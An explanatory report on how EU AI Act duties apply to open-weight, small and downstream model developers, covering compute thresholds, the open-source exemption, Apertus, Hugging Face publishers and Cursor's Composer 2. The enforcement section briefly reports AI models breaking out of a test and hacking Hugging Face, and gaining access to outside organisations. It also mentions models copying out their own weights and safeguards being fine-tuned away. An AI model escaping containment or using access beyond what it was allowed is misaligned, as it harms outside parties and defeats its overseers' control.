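# How open-weight and small AI developers meet safety duties written for large laboratories

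## What the duties require and what they assume

AI safety laws place duties on companies that build, change or use AI models. Lawmakers wrote most of these duties with a large laboratory in mind, one that trains a model, runs it on its own servers, monitors how customers use it and can switch it off. But many developers publish a model for anyone to download, retrain a model that someone else made, or are small firms that build a product around one. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers these developers too.

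A language model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training adjusts bit by bit until the model predicts text well. The developer of a closed model keeps these numbers on its own servers. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, so the developer can log the requests, filter the answers, suspend an abusive account or replace the model overnight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers as files. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. The developer does not see what they do with it and cannot get the copies back. (Open-weight is a looser term than open-source, because the training data and code may stay private and the licence may restrict use.)

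Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its skills or behaviour. Laboratories use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and follow instructions. These alignment properties are stored in the same weights as the model's skills, so anyone who has the weights can try to train them away. Filters and monitoring run separately on the developer's servers, so people who download the model do not get them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily, but can also remove the guardrails.

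### From developer to deployer

Suppose a laboratory in China uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. A start-up in Lyon fine-tunes the model on legal texts and uploads the result. A software firm in Turin builds that version into a program that checks contracts, and an insurer in Vienna buys the program for its staff.

The laboratory is the model's provider, the party that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Being outside the EU or giving the model away does not change this. Uploading the model to Hugging Face does not make Hugging Face the provider, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) the developer keeps that role when someone else hosts the files. The start-up is a downstream modifier and becomes a provider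 only if its change is large. The Commission's rough threshold is a third of the original training compute. The Turin firm is the provider of an AI system, a product with a model inside. The AI Act has separate rules for systems, which are strictest in sensitive areas such as hiring. The insurer is the deployer because it uses the system in its professional work.

If a laboratory has clearly excluded the EU market for its model, and a small firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the guidelines treat the firm as the model's provider. This is a risk for small firms because they then owe duties concerning a training run they did not observe.

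Even without the trap, the laboratory and the insurer each have only part of the relevant information. The laboratory knows what went into the model but nothing about the insurer. When the program makes mistakes, the insurer sees them but cannot tell whose training caused them.

### Two tiers and two thresholds

The AI Act sets a lower tier of duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one able to do a wide range of tasks, and an upper tier for providers of systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Each tier has a threshold based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The law presumes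 that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as systemic-risk.

For many language models a developer can estimate the figure from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out the correction. The guidelines apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

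6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is just short of the lower threshold. A second model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it over the threshold. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model crosses it. To reach the upper threshold, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens.

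The formula holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Developers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in either direction. But compute is only a proxy for capability, as the Commission concedes. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total. A small developer can therefore have a model much more capable than its FLOP figure suggests, and the Commission would have to judge it on its capabilities.

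### Sorting the duties

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the main duties for the lower tier of models, and Article 55 adds those for systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists both sets. For a developer with less control over its model than a large laboratory has, what a duty demands matters more than which article contains it, though the Act does not sort the duties this way. A developer can finish some duties before release. Others require continuing control of the model, and some mainly require money and staff, regardless of who holds the weights.

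| Duty | Can a developer finish it before release? | Does it need control afterwards? | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 53) | Yes, if development stops there | No | Moderate |
| Information for system builders (Art. 53) | Yes, if development stops there | No | Moderate |
| Copyright policy (Art. 53) | Mostly | No | Moderate |
| Training-data summary (Art. 53) | Yes | No | Low, with good records |
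| Model evaluation (Art. 55) | In part | No | High |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Art. 55) | In part | Yes, for most mitigation | High |
| Incident reporting (Art. 55) | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Cybersecurity (Art. 55) | Yes, if the weights are then public | Only while the weights are secret | High |

The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use. The provider gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. A separate document for system builders covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, and how to integrate it. Providers must keep both documents up to date for the model's whole life, but most updates result from the provider's own work on the model. The guidelines count a provider's later development as part of the same model and treat changes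 by other parties separately, so a developer who publishes weights and doesn't change them afterward has little to revise. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documents if they meet certain conditions.

Open-weight developers must still meet the other two Article 53 duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data. The policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects the reservations of rights holders who do not want their work used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the official template, the summary covers public and private datasets, scraped material, user data and synthetic data, as well as steps such as the removal of illegal content. Both duties concern training, so a careful developer can meet them by release day. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative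 there under Article 54, unless the open-source exemption applies. Having a representative does not require control of the model, but it is an ongoing expense.

The first duty in the upper tier, notification, costs little. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP, often before training ends, since developers plan their compute in advance. Evaluation is harder because it is expensive and there are few established testers. It requires standardised protocols, state-of-the-art tools and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the harmful behaviour. Developers can still meet this duty after publishing the weights, because they keep a copy and outsiders can repeat the tests on theirs. In 2025 the Commission described the field of external evaluators as still developing and expected their methods to be inconsistent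 at first.

The assumption that the developer is a large laboratory matters most for risk mitigation. The guidelines require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins with the main training run and includes the model's use. Before release, any developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse. After release, when someone discovers a new way to defeat a closed model's refusals, its provider can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can reproduce the attack on its own copy, warn people and publish a corrected version, but the old version keeps running wherever people have it. An open-weight developer can therefore still assess risks after publication, but can no longer carry out most mitigation. The guidelines ask for measures that are "effective, adequate,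 and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about how much a developer must do once it cannot control the model.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. A company that hosts its model can search its logs, but a developer that has published the weights depends on users, researchers and journalists to tell it what happened, so it can report the incidents it hears about but can't fully meet the duty to track them.

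The cybersecurity duty requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, above all against theft. The AI Office counts the escape of a model's parameters as a serious incident, even if the model itself copies them out. A developer who plans to publish the weights needs this protection only until release. After that the weights are public and the duty is easy to meet, even though its purpose was to keep them from people who might misuse them.

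### How capable open models have become

This matters largely because open models are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a comparison of their cyber skills. It gave the models 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. Two of the open models came from Chinese companies. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Across all its cyber tests, including simulated networks, the institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

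The Institute warned that its result does not predict how future open models will compare. A separate estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, places the newer GLM-5.3 at the long end of that range. Either way, the lag is well under a year. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish weights, and so have OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral.

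The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. After a closed model gains a new attack skill, they have some months before people can run a model with a similar skill on their own machines, unmonitored. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass because no one controls access.

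### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The AI Office can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model through an online interface or by accessing the source code. It can also require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters more for small developers because it is the maximum fine for every company with a turnover below €500 million.

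Open-weight models are easier to evaluate than to recall, because the AI Office can download them like anyone else. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A developer can withdraw an open model, in the sense of no longer supplying it, by deleting a page. To recall the model, the developer would have to take existing copies out of use, and nobody has a list of who holds them.

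So far the AI Office has preferred to hold technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Staffing is one reason to expect selective enforcement. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 145 people at the AI Office, 34 of them in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. A campaigner told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The office can also get help from firms that build on a model, which can report its provider through a channel announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

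The first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent out a "Simple request for information". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reported that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A developer that has published its weights can say little about preventing theft or monitoring use. More than 30 companies received requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) placed them in the US, Europe and Asia, and Euractiv described the wider batch of requests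 as being about copyright. If that pattern holds, most developers' first contact with the AI Office will concern duties they could have completed before release.

The Commission has put the most pressure on two closed laboratories. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own had gained access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was still assessing the replies and had opened no formal proceedings, though Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that it might do so that month or in January. Legal experts doubt that the Act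 covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

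## The open-source exemption: Apertus and ordinary Hugging Face publishers

A provider that gives its model away under an open-source licence has fewer duties under the AI Act than other providers. Article 53(2) exempts it from preparing the technical documentation and the information for system builders, and Article 54(6) exempts it from appointing an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

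Recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already been open about it. The European Commission says the two data duties still apply because weights reveal little about training data. Anyone who has the weights can measure how the model behaves, but cannot look up which books it learned from or whether the developer respected the authors' wishes.

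The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Their providers must meet every Article 53 duty and the safety duties of Article 55, and must appoint a representative if they are outside the EU. Publishing a model can replace some of the documentation about it, but it does not reduce the harm a very capable model could do.

Many people who upload models don't need the exemption because they are not providers. According to Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), the Act covers only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and excludes those developed solely for scientific research. A hobbyist who occasionally shares a model is probably not covered, but a non-profit that releases models regularly might be. Under EU guidance on product law, this depends on how regular the supply is, the product's characteristics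 and the supplier's intentions, but how these criteria apply to AI models was still unsettled when the guide was published.

### The Commission's conditions

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must grant everyone the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, take no payment for them, and make certain information public. A provider that withholds any of the four rights loses the whole exemption. The Commission's guidelines list what is and is not acceptable.

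| Condition | Acceptable | Disqualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reasonable security checks on users | Payment, or unfair exclusion by country of origin |
| Use | Credit to the author; proportionate safety limits | Research-only or non-commercial terms; caps on user numbers |
| Modification | Duty to share changes under similar terms | Payment or other restrictions |
| Redistribution | Credit, copyright notices, similar licence terms | A ban on passing on the model or its components |
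| No monetisation | Optional paid support or premium versions | Paid licences for commercial use; compulsory support contracts |
| Public information | Weights, architecture, inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations, integration instructions | Withholding any of these |

The condition on use is the hardest to judge. Open-source licences traditionally allow use for any purpose, and the Commission starts from the same position. But it lets developers prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Developers could presumably ban using the model to make nerve agents, but not using it to build competing products. The Commission gives no examples of acceptable safety terms, so developers have to guess about less clear cases.

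A free model can also count as monetised. The Commission treats requiring users' personal data in return for access like a payment, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. It takes the same view of a model available only on the developer's own site, alongside paid advertisements. Deals between microenterprises, which are firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, do not count as monetisation.

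The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will follow the guidelines' interpretation when it enforces the Act, so they are close to binding in practice for a small developer.

### A permissive licence and Meta's

Apache 2.0 is a common software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the licensed work, including commercially, if they keep the legal notices. Hugging Face expects Apache 2.0, the MIT licence and OpenMDW, a licence written for models, to meet the Commission's test. A developer that uses one of these, charges nothing and documents how to use the model should qualify for the exemption.

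Meta's Llama 3 is also free to download, and most companies may build products on it. But its licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission says that user caps like this disqualify a model from the exemption. The Llama 3 licence also bars people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, which is hard to defend as a safety measure. Hugging Face's guide therefore lists the smallest Llama 3 model as outside the exemption, and OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as inside it. Milder terms are harder to classify. For example, the licence of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which Willison quotes, requires products with large revenues to display the model's name.

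The user cap in Meta's licence affects only a handful of the world's largest companies, but Meta loses the exemption because of it, no matter who uses the model. Meta can easily afford the two documents and the representative it must then provide. A start-up outside the EU that copies the licence because it looks professional takes on the same duties with much less money.

The test also does not measure how dangerous a model is. Below the systemic-risk tier, a weak model under a research-only licence requires more paperwork than a far more capable one under Apache 2.0.

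### Apertus

Apertus (Latin for "open") shows what a careful open developer can do. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built it with the national supercomputing centre CSCS and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe training both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Apertus is a dense model, so the formula for training compute applies to the larger version:

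6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. The smaller model used about 7.2 × 10^23, so both are general-purpose models in the lower tier and can use the exemption. A model of about 111 billion parameters trained on the same data would have reached the systemic-risk threshold.

The Apertus team put most of its compliance effort into the training data. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Developers who check this file only when they crawl can still end up with pages whose owners have since opted out, because much training text comes from crawls made years before websites began blocking AI companies. The Apertus team took the opt-outs in force in January 2025 and applied them to earlier crawls. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team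 also dropped its articles from a 2015 crawl. The team also filtered out personal data and toxic text.

It then tried to stop the model from reciting what remained. In ordinary training, the model predicts every token in a passage and the training algorithm corrects each prediction. The Goldfish method skips the correction for some tokens. When the model later starts to recite the passage, it reaches a token it wasn't trained to predict, and its output usually departs from the original text. The algorithm must skip the same tokens every time the passage appears, or the model would learn them from another copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed verbatim recall even of text the model had been trained on 128 times.

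Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can also process images and sound. The Swiss National AI Institute, the partnership of the two universities, reports 17 trillion text tokens in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). If the larger model saw each token once, its training took about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP before counting images and sound, which is closer to the threshold but still below it. The team reused its January 2025 list of opt-outs, although the new data run to April 2026. A site that opted out during those fifteen months could therefore still have old pages in the training set.

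The institute also overstates what Goldfish does. It reports skipping one token in 50 on average, and concludes that the method prevents verbatim memorisation of anything longer than 50 tokens. If the skipped tokens fall at random, the chance that a stretch of 50 tokens contains none of them is

(49/50)^50 ≈ 0.36

or more than a third. For 200 tokens the chance is below 2%. Goldfish makes long recitations unlikely, which is worth a lot, but 50 tokens is an average and not a limit.

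The summary fills eight pages of the Commission's template. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). On the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, the first Apertus received an A and an A+. Pleias, a small French developer, received A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. Open models can also get low grades, as DeepSeek-V4 did with D+ for both.

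Developers evidently don't need to be rich to meet this duty. A developer that publishes its training data anyway loses nothing by describing it, while a company facing copyright suits may have reasons to stay vague. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab complained that many providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and that none listed the sites they had crawled. The lab has since raised its count from 39 summaries to 80, and lists 46 models that still lack one.

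Apertus 1.5's transparency grade fell to B+, perhaps partly because the institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers and creating synthetic data but gave no details of either.

#### Does Apertus qualify?

Apertus carries the Apache 2.0 licence, but users must also accept a separate use policy. The original terms, in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus*, required users to cover ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, and the download form collected their name, country and affiliation. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative asks users on its *Apertus v1.5 8B* page to accept both the licence and a use policy and to share their email address and username.

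The Commission allows security checks on users, but it treats collecting personal data as monetisation if the purpose goes beyond security. It is unclear whether a contact form goes beyond that purpose, and a promise to cover legal claims is not a safety restriction. The institute left the field for an EU representative blank in its summary, which makes sense if it considers itself exempt. The AI Office is unlikely to act against a public research project over a download form, but a company that copied the arrangement would take a greater risk.

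The Apertus team also uses the use policy to try to keep some control after release. When someone asks a closed provider to delete their personal data, the provider can block it on its own servers. The Apertus team cannot do that for copies on other people's machines. It promised instead to publish a file of hash values, digital fingerprints that let software recognise personal data without listing it openly. It advised users to download the file every six months and use it to filter the model's answers. The team writes on the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-70B-2509* page that no filter is available yet. When one is released, it will work only for users who install it.

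#### What it took

The Swiss Confederation funded and supported Apertus, according to the project's page at USI, the university in Lugano. Training took three months on more than 4,000 chips of the Alps supercomputer, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. The technical report credits about a hundred people, including two advisers from the law firm Vischer. Few small developers have access to a national supercomputer or have lawyers on the project.

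But most of those resources went into training a large model from scratch, which a small company would rarely attempt. Under the exemption, the team only had to adopt a copyright policy and complete an eight-page form, and good records made the form easier. The team went further by publishing transparency documentation that the exemption would have let it skip, releasing its code and intermediate versions of the model, and running safety tests that the Act does not require in the lower tier. It also advised against deploying Apertus without further alignment and testing for the particular use.

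The data rules did not obviously make the model worse. On the team's own set of general language tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8% for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5. But the Llama and Qwen models were already older models in September 2025. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness.

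The Swiss AI Initiative now describes Apertus a little more cautiously. In mid-2026 its website still advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the requirements of the AI Act. By October the heading was "Responsible at Scale" and the mention of the Act was gone.

### Ordinary publishers on Hugging Face

Most people who publish models have no legal advisers, and few of them mention the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected about 4.2 million cards, the pages on which Hugging Face publishers describe a model, dataset or demo application. It also collected more than a million discussions and over 70 million commits, which are records of changes to files. The collection covers all public material created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

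The researchers searched this material for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two of them read each of the 3,332 matches and independently assigned it to a category, agreeing 96% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. They discarded more than half of the matches, many because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

That left 1,394 cards that really concern the Act, 0.033% of the total. Of these, 1,129 contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some publishers declare that their model complies. Others tell users in the EU that they are responsible for compliance, or point to the original model's developer. Few publishers explain what they did to comply, so readers can't check whether they complied.

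The 0.033% figure doesn't measure compliance, because many uploads are small fine-tunes, copies in another file format, datasets or hobby projects, and their publishers may owe nothing under Article 53. The researchers also counted only English text that named the Act, and a publisher can write a decent copyright policy without naming it. Still, the law firm Slaughter and May notes that a provider must put the training-data summary on every public channel through which it distributes the model. For a publisher on Hugging Face, that includes the model's page. One would therefore expect more than about a thousand of the two million model cards to mention the Act, even if most publishers are exempt from most of it.

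Publishers claimed in nine cards that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One argued that its model was not a general-purpose model because it fell below the Act's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That threshold is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, and the guidelines describe it as indicative and allow for a smaller model to count if it is unusually capable. The publisher may well be right that the model is not general-purpose, since most models of that size are not. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that a model outside this category can still fall under other parts of the Act, for instance if someone uses it in hiring.

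At least one publisher responded by withdrawing models. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators from 2022, announced in a discussion on the platform that they had retired both, partly to simplify their range and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" in 2026. The Article 53 duties do not start until August 2027 for models of that age, so the owners may have been thinking of the Act's labelling rules for AI-generated images. Either way, the decision makes commercial sense, because documenting the training data of a four-year-old model that few customers need takes more work than taking down a page. People who already have the files can keep using them, but newcomers lose an official source for models that researchers may still want to study.

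Other users do little to enforce the rules. The researchers found 15 discussions in which someone alleged a violation of the Act, and one user opened ten of them. Other people reported that user for spam in three cases.

### Missing licences and thin cards

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers stay silent because they assume the open-source exemption covers them. Often it can't, because without a licence users have no clear permission to copy or change a model, so the first condition fails. The researchers cite an earlier study in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about half of the models had no licence. A commercial publisher who forgets to fill in the licence field may have to produce two more documents than a competitor who entered "apache-2.0".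 The mistake is easy to fix, and Hugging Face could help by warning people about a missing licence before they publish.

Popular models are more likely to have a licence, but their safety documentation is not much better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card and 85% had a licence, but only 21.2% had a use policy. About three quarters of the cards mentioned safety, often only to warn that the model may produce harmful content. Developers rarely described how they had tested for harm, what failures they found, or which kinds of attack defeated the safeguards. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was. The team measured thoroughness by counting keywords, which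 if anything overstates it, because a developer can mention biological weapons without having tested for them.

The cards also leave out where a model's behaviour comes from. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, or let another model judge its answers, and the trained model can pick up habits of refusal or bias. A company that builds on the model, for example to make a hiring tool, usually cannot find out whether it was trained this way.

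Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to fill these gaps. A developer would use it to name the models and synthetic data that shaped its own model, describe how it trained the model to behave, and report safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers already know most of this on release day, so the card would suit those who lose control of a model afterward, though the testing would take small publishers the most work.

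They also want standard use policies and new licences that make those policies binding. Apache 2.0 deliberately grants broad rights without conditions, so a use policy published next to it, as Apertus's is, may have no legal force. Someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have seen or agreed to the policy. The maker of *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only version of Apertus, chose to put the same acceptance step in front of the download, but another maker might not.

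A binding licence would fix that, but the more uses it forbids, the harder it becomes to pass the Commission's test for open source. A developer that fails the test loses its exemption from producing the two documents. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms, which leaves room for a short list of prohibited uses. The longer policies many companies write, which also cover things like spam or unlicensed professional advice, look riskier.

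#### How restrictions disappear

Even binding restrictions tend to get lost as people build on one another's models. Responsible AI licences (RAILs) let anyone modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that these prohibitions should generally pass to every derivative. If someone fine-tunes such a model and uploads it under an ordinary open licence, the next user won't see the prohibitions.

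Two large studies suggest that this sort of loss is common. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* covers 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Restrictive clauses disappeared in 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) follows whole supply chains across the two platforms and finds that 37.5% of them, or 32,901 chains, lose at least one category of licence terms. These figures cover many kinds of restrictions, including duties to share changes or avoid commercial use, so they do not show how often safety terms disappear. But a person who overlooks one kind of term will probably overlook the others. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in the platform's data fields, which makes the terms of those datasets hard to trace.

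Publishers can omit licence restrictions without acting in bad faith. One group released speech models for Central Kurdish, fine-tuned from F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code has the permissive MIT licence, but its weights are for non-commercial use only. The group also used audiobooks whose owners had not allowed derivative works. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found neither restriction on the model card or the dataset card, but does not blame the researchers, who had inherited both restrictions from the material they used. It is also legally unsettled whether a fine-tuned model is a derivative of an audiobook, because nobody wrote those licences with model weights in mind.

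The license label on a model is therefore weak evidence that it qualifies for the exemption. If an earlier developer allowed only non-commercial use, a developer who builds on that model cannot grant full rights by labeling the new one "MIT", and may claim the exemption in good faith without qualifying for it.

### Transparency and capability

A critic can object that the exemption rewards transparency, when a model's danger comes from its capabilities. Publishing the weights lets anyone use those capabilities without supervision, so on this view lawmakers should require more of open developers than of closed ones.

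The reply, based on recital 102, is that the exemption covers only duties to provide information. Article 55 does not require the developer of a closed model in the lower tier to test for dangerous capabilities or reduce systemic risks, so an open competitor avoids no safety duty by being open. Once a model is capable enough for the upper tier, the exemption ends and open and closed developers have the same duties. The critic's objection is therefore mostly to the line between the tiers, which abolishing the exemption would not move.

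This reply is right about how the law works, but it relies on publication as a substitute for the waived documents, and publication is only a partial substitute. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must describe the model's capabilities and limitations. The waived technical documentation would also cover how the developer tested the model and what the tests showed. Weights don't contain that information. They don't contain a list of the training data either, which is why the Commission kept the data duties.

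The gap matters most for distilled models, which can be more capable than their training compute suggests. The Commission has to notice such a model before designating it as systemic-risk, and the exemption removes one of the documents that could have alerted the Commission. The AI Office could test the weights itself but has few staff to do so. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers also have no agreed standard for judging, before release, whether a model is too capable to publish. If the Commission designates the model a few months after release, the developer loses the exemption, but the weights are already public.

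## Cursor's Composer 2 and the rule for companies that modify a model

The open-source exemption helps developers who publish their models. Many companies instead take a published model, train it further and sell access to the result. The European Commission expects few of these "downstream modifiers" to become providers, because most change the model only a little. Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, looks like an exception. It says it used several times as much compute to modify a Chinese open-weight model as the original developer used to train it.

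### A coding model with an unnamed base

Cursor's main product is a code editor in which AI models write and change software. It offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also compete with it through their own coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes Cursor's in-house models as a way to depend less on these rivals. Cursor launched the latest of them, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026 at $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from another developer's model.

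Users soon spotted references to Kimi and asked Cursor to explain them, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). On 20 March, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

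The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what Cursor did with the other three quarters. The team first trained K2.5 further on predicting text, as in its original training, using a large collection that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to good attempts. The tasks imitated real sessions in Cursor's editor. The team rewarded working code, good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

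Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, again building on K2.5 but using 25 times as many artificial tasks. This time its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, named Moonshot. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts the company's own share of the compute at 85%. Build Fast with AI (2026) reports that the rest of Cursor's chart is K2.5 and Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, at 7.5% each.

### One third of the original compute

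The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it does not specify when the company that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Companies would struggle to apply that test on its own, so the Commission added an indicative threshold, under which a modifier counts as a provider if it used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. According to The Stack, a spokesperson explained that many European businesses modify existing models and that a small change should not burden them with every duty.

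Some modifiers cannot find out how much compute the original developer used, or even estimate it. For them the Commission replaces the original model's compute with one of its general thresholds:

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

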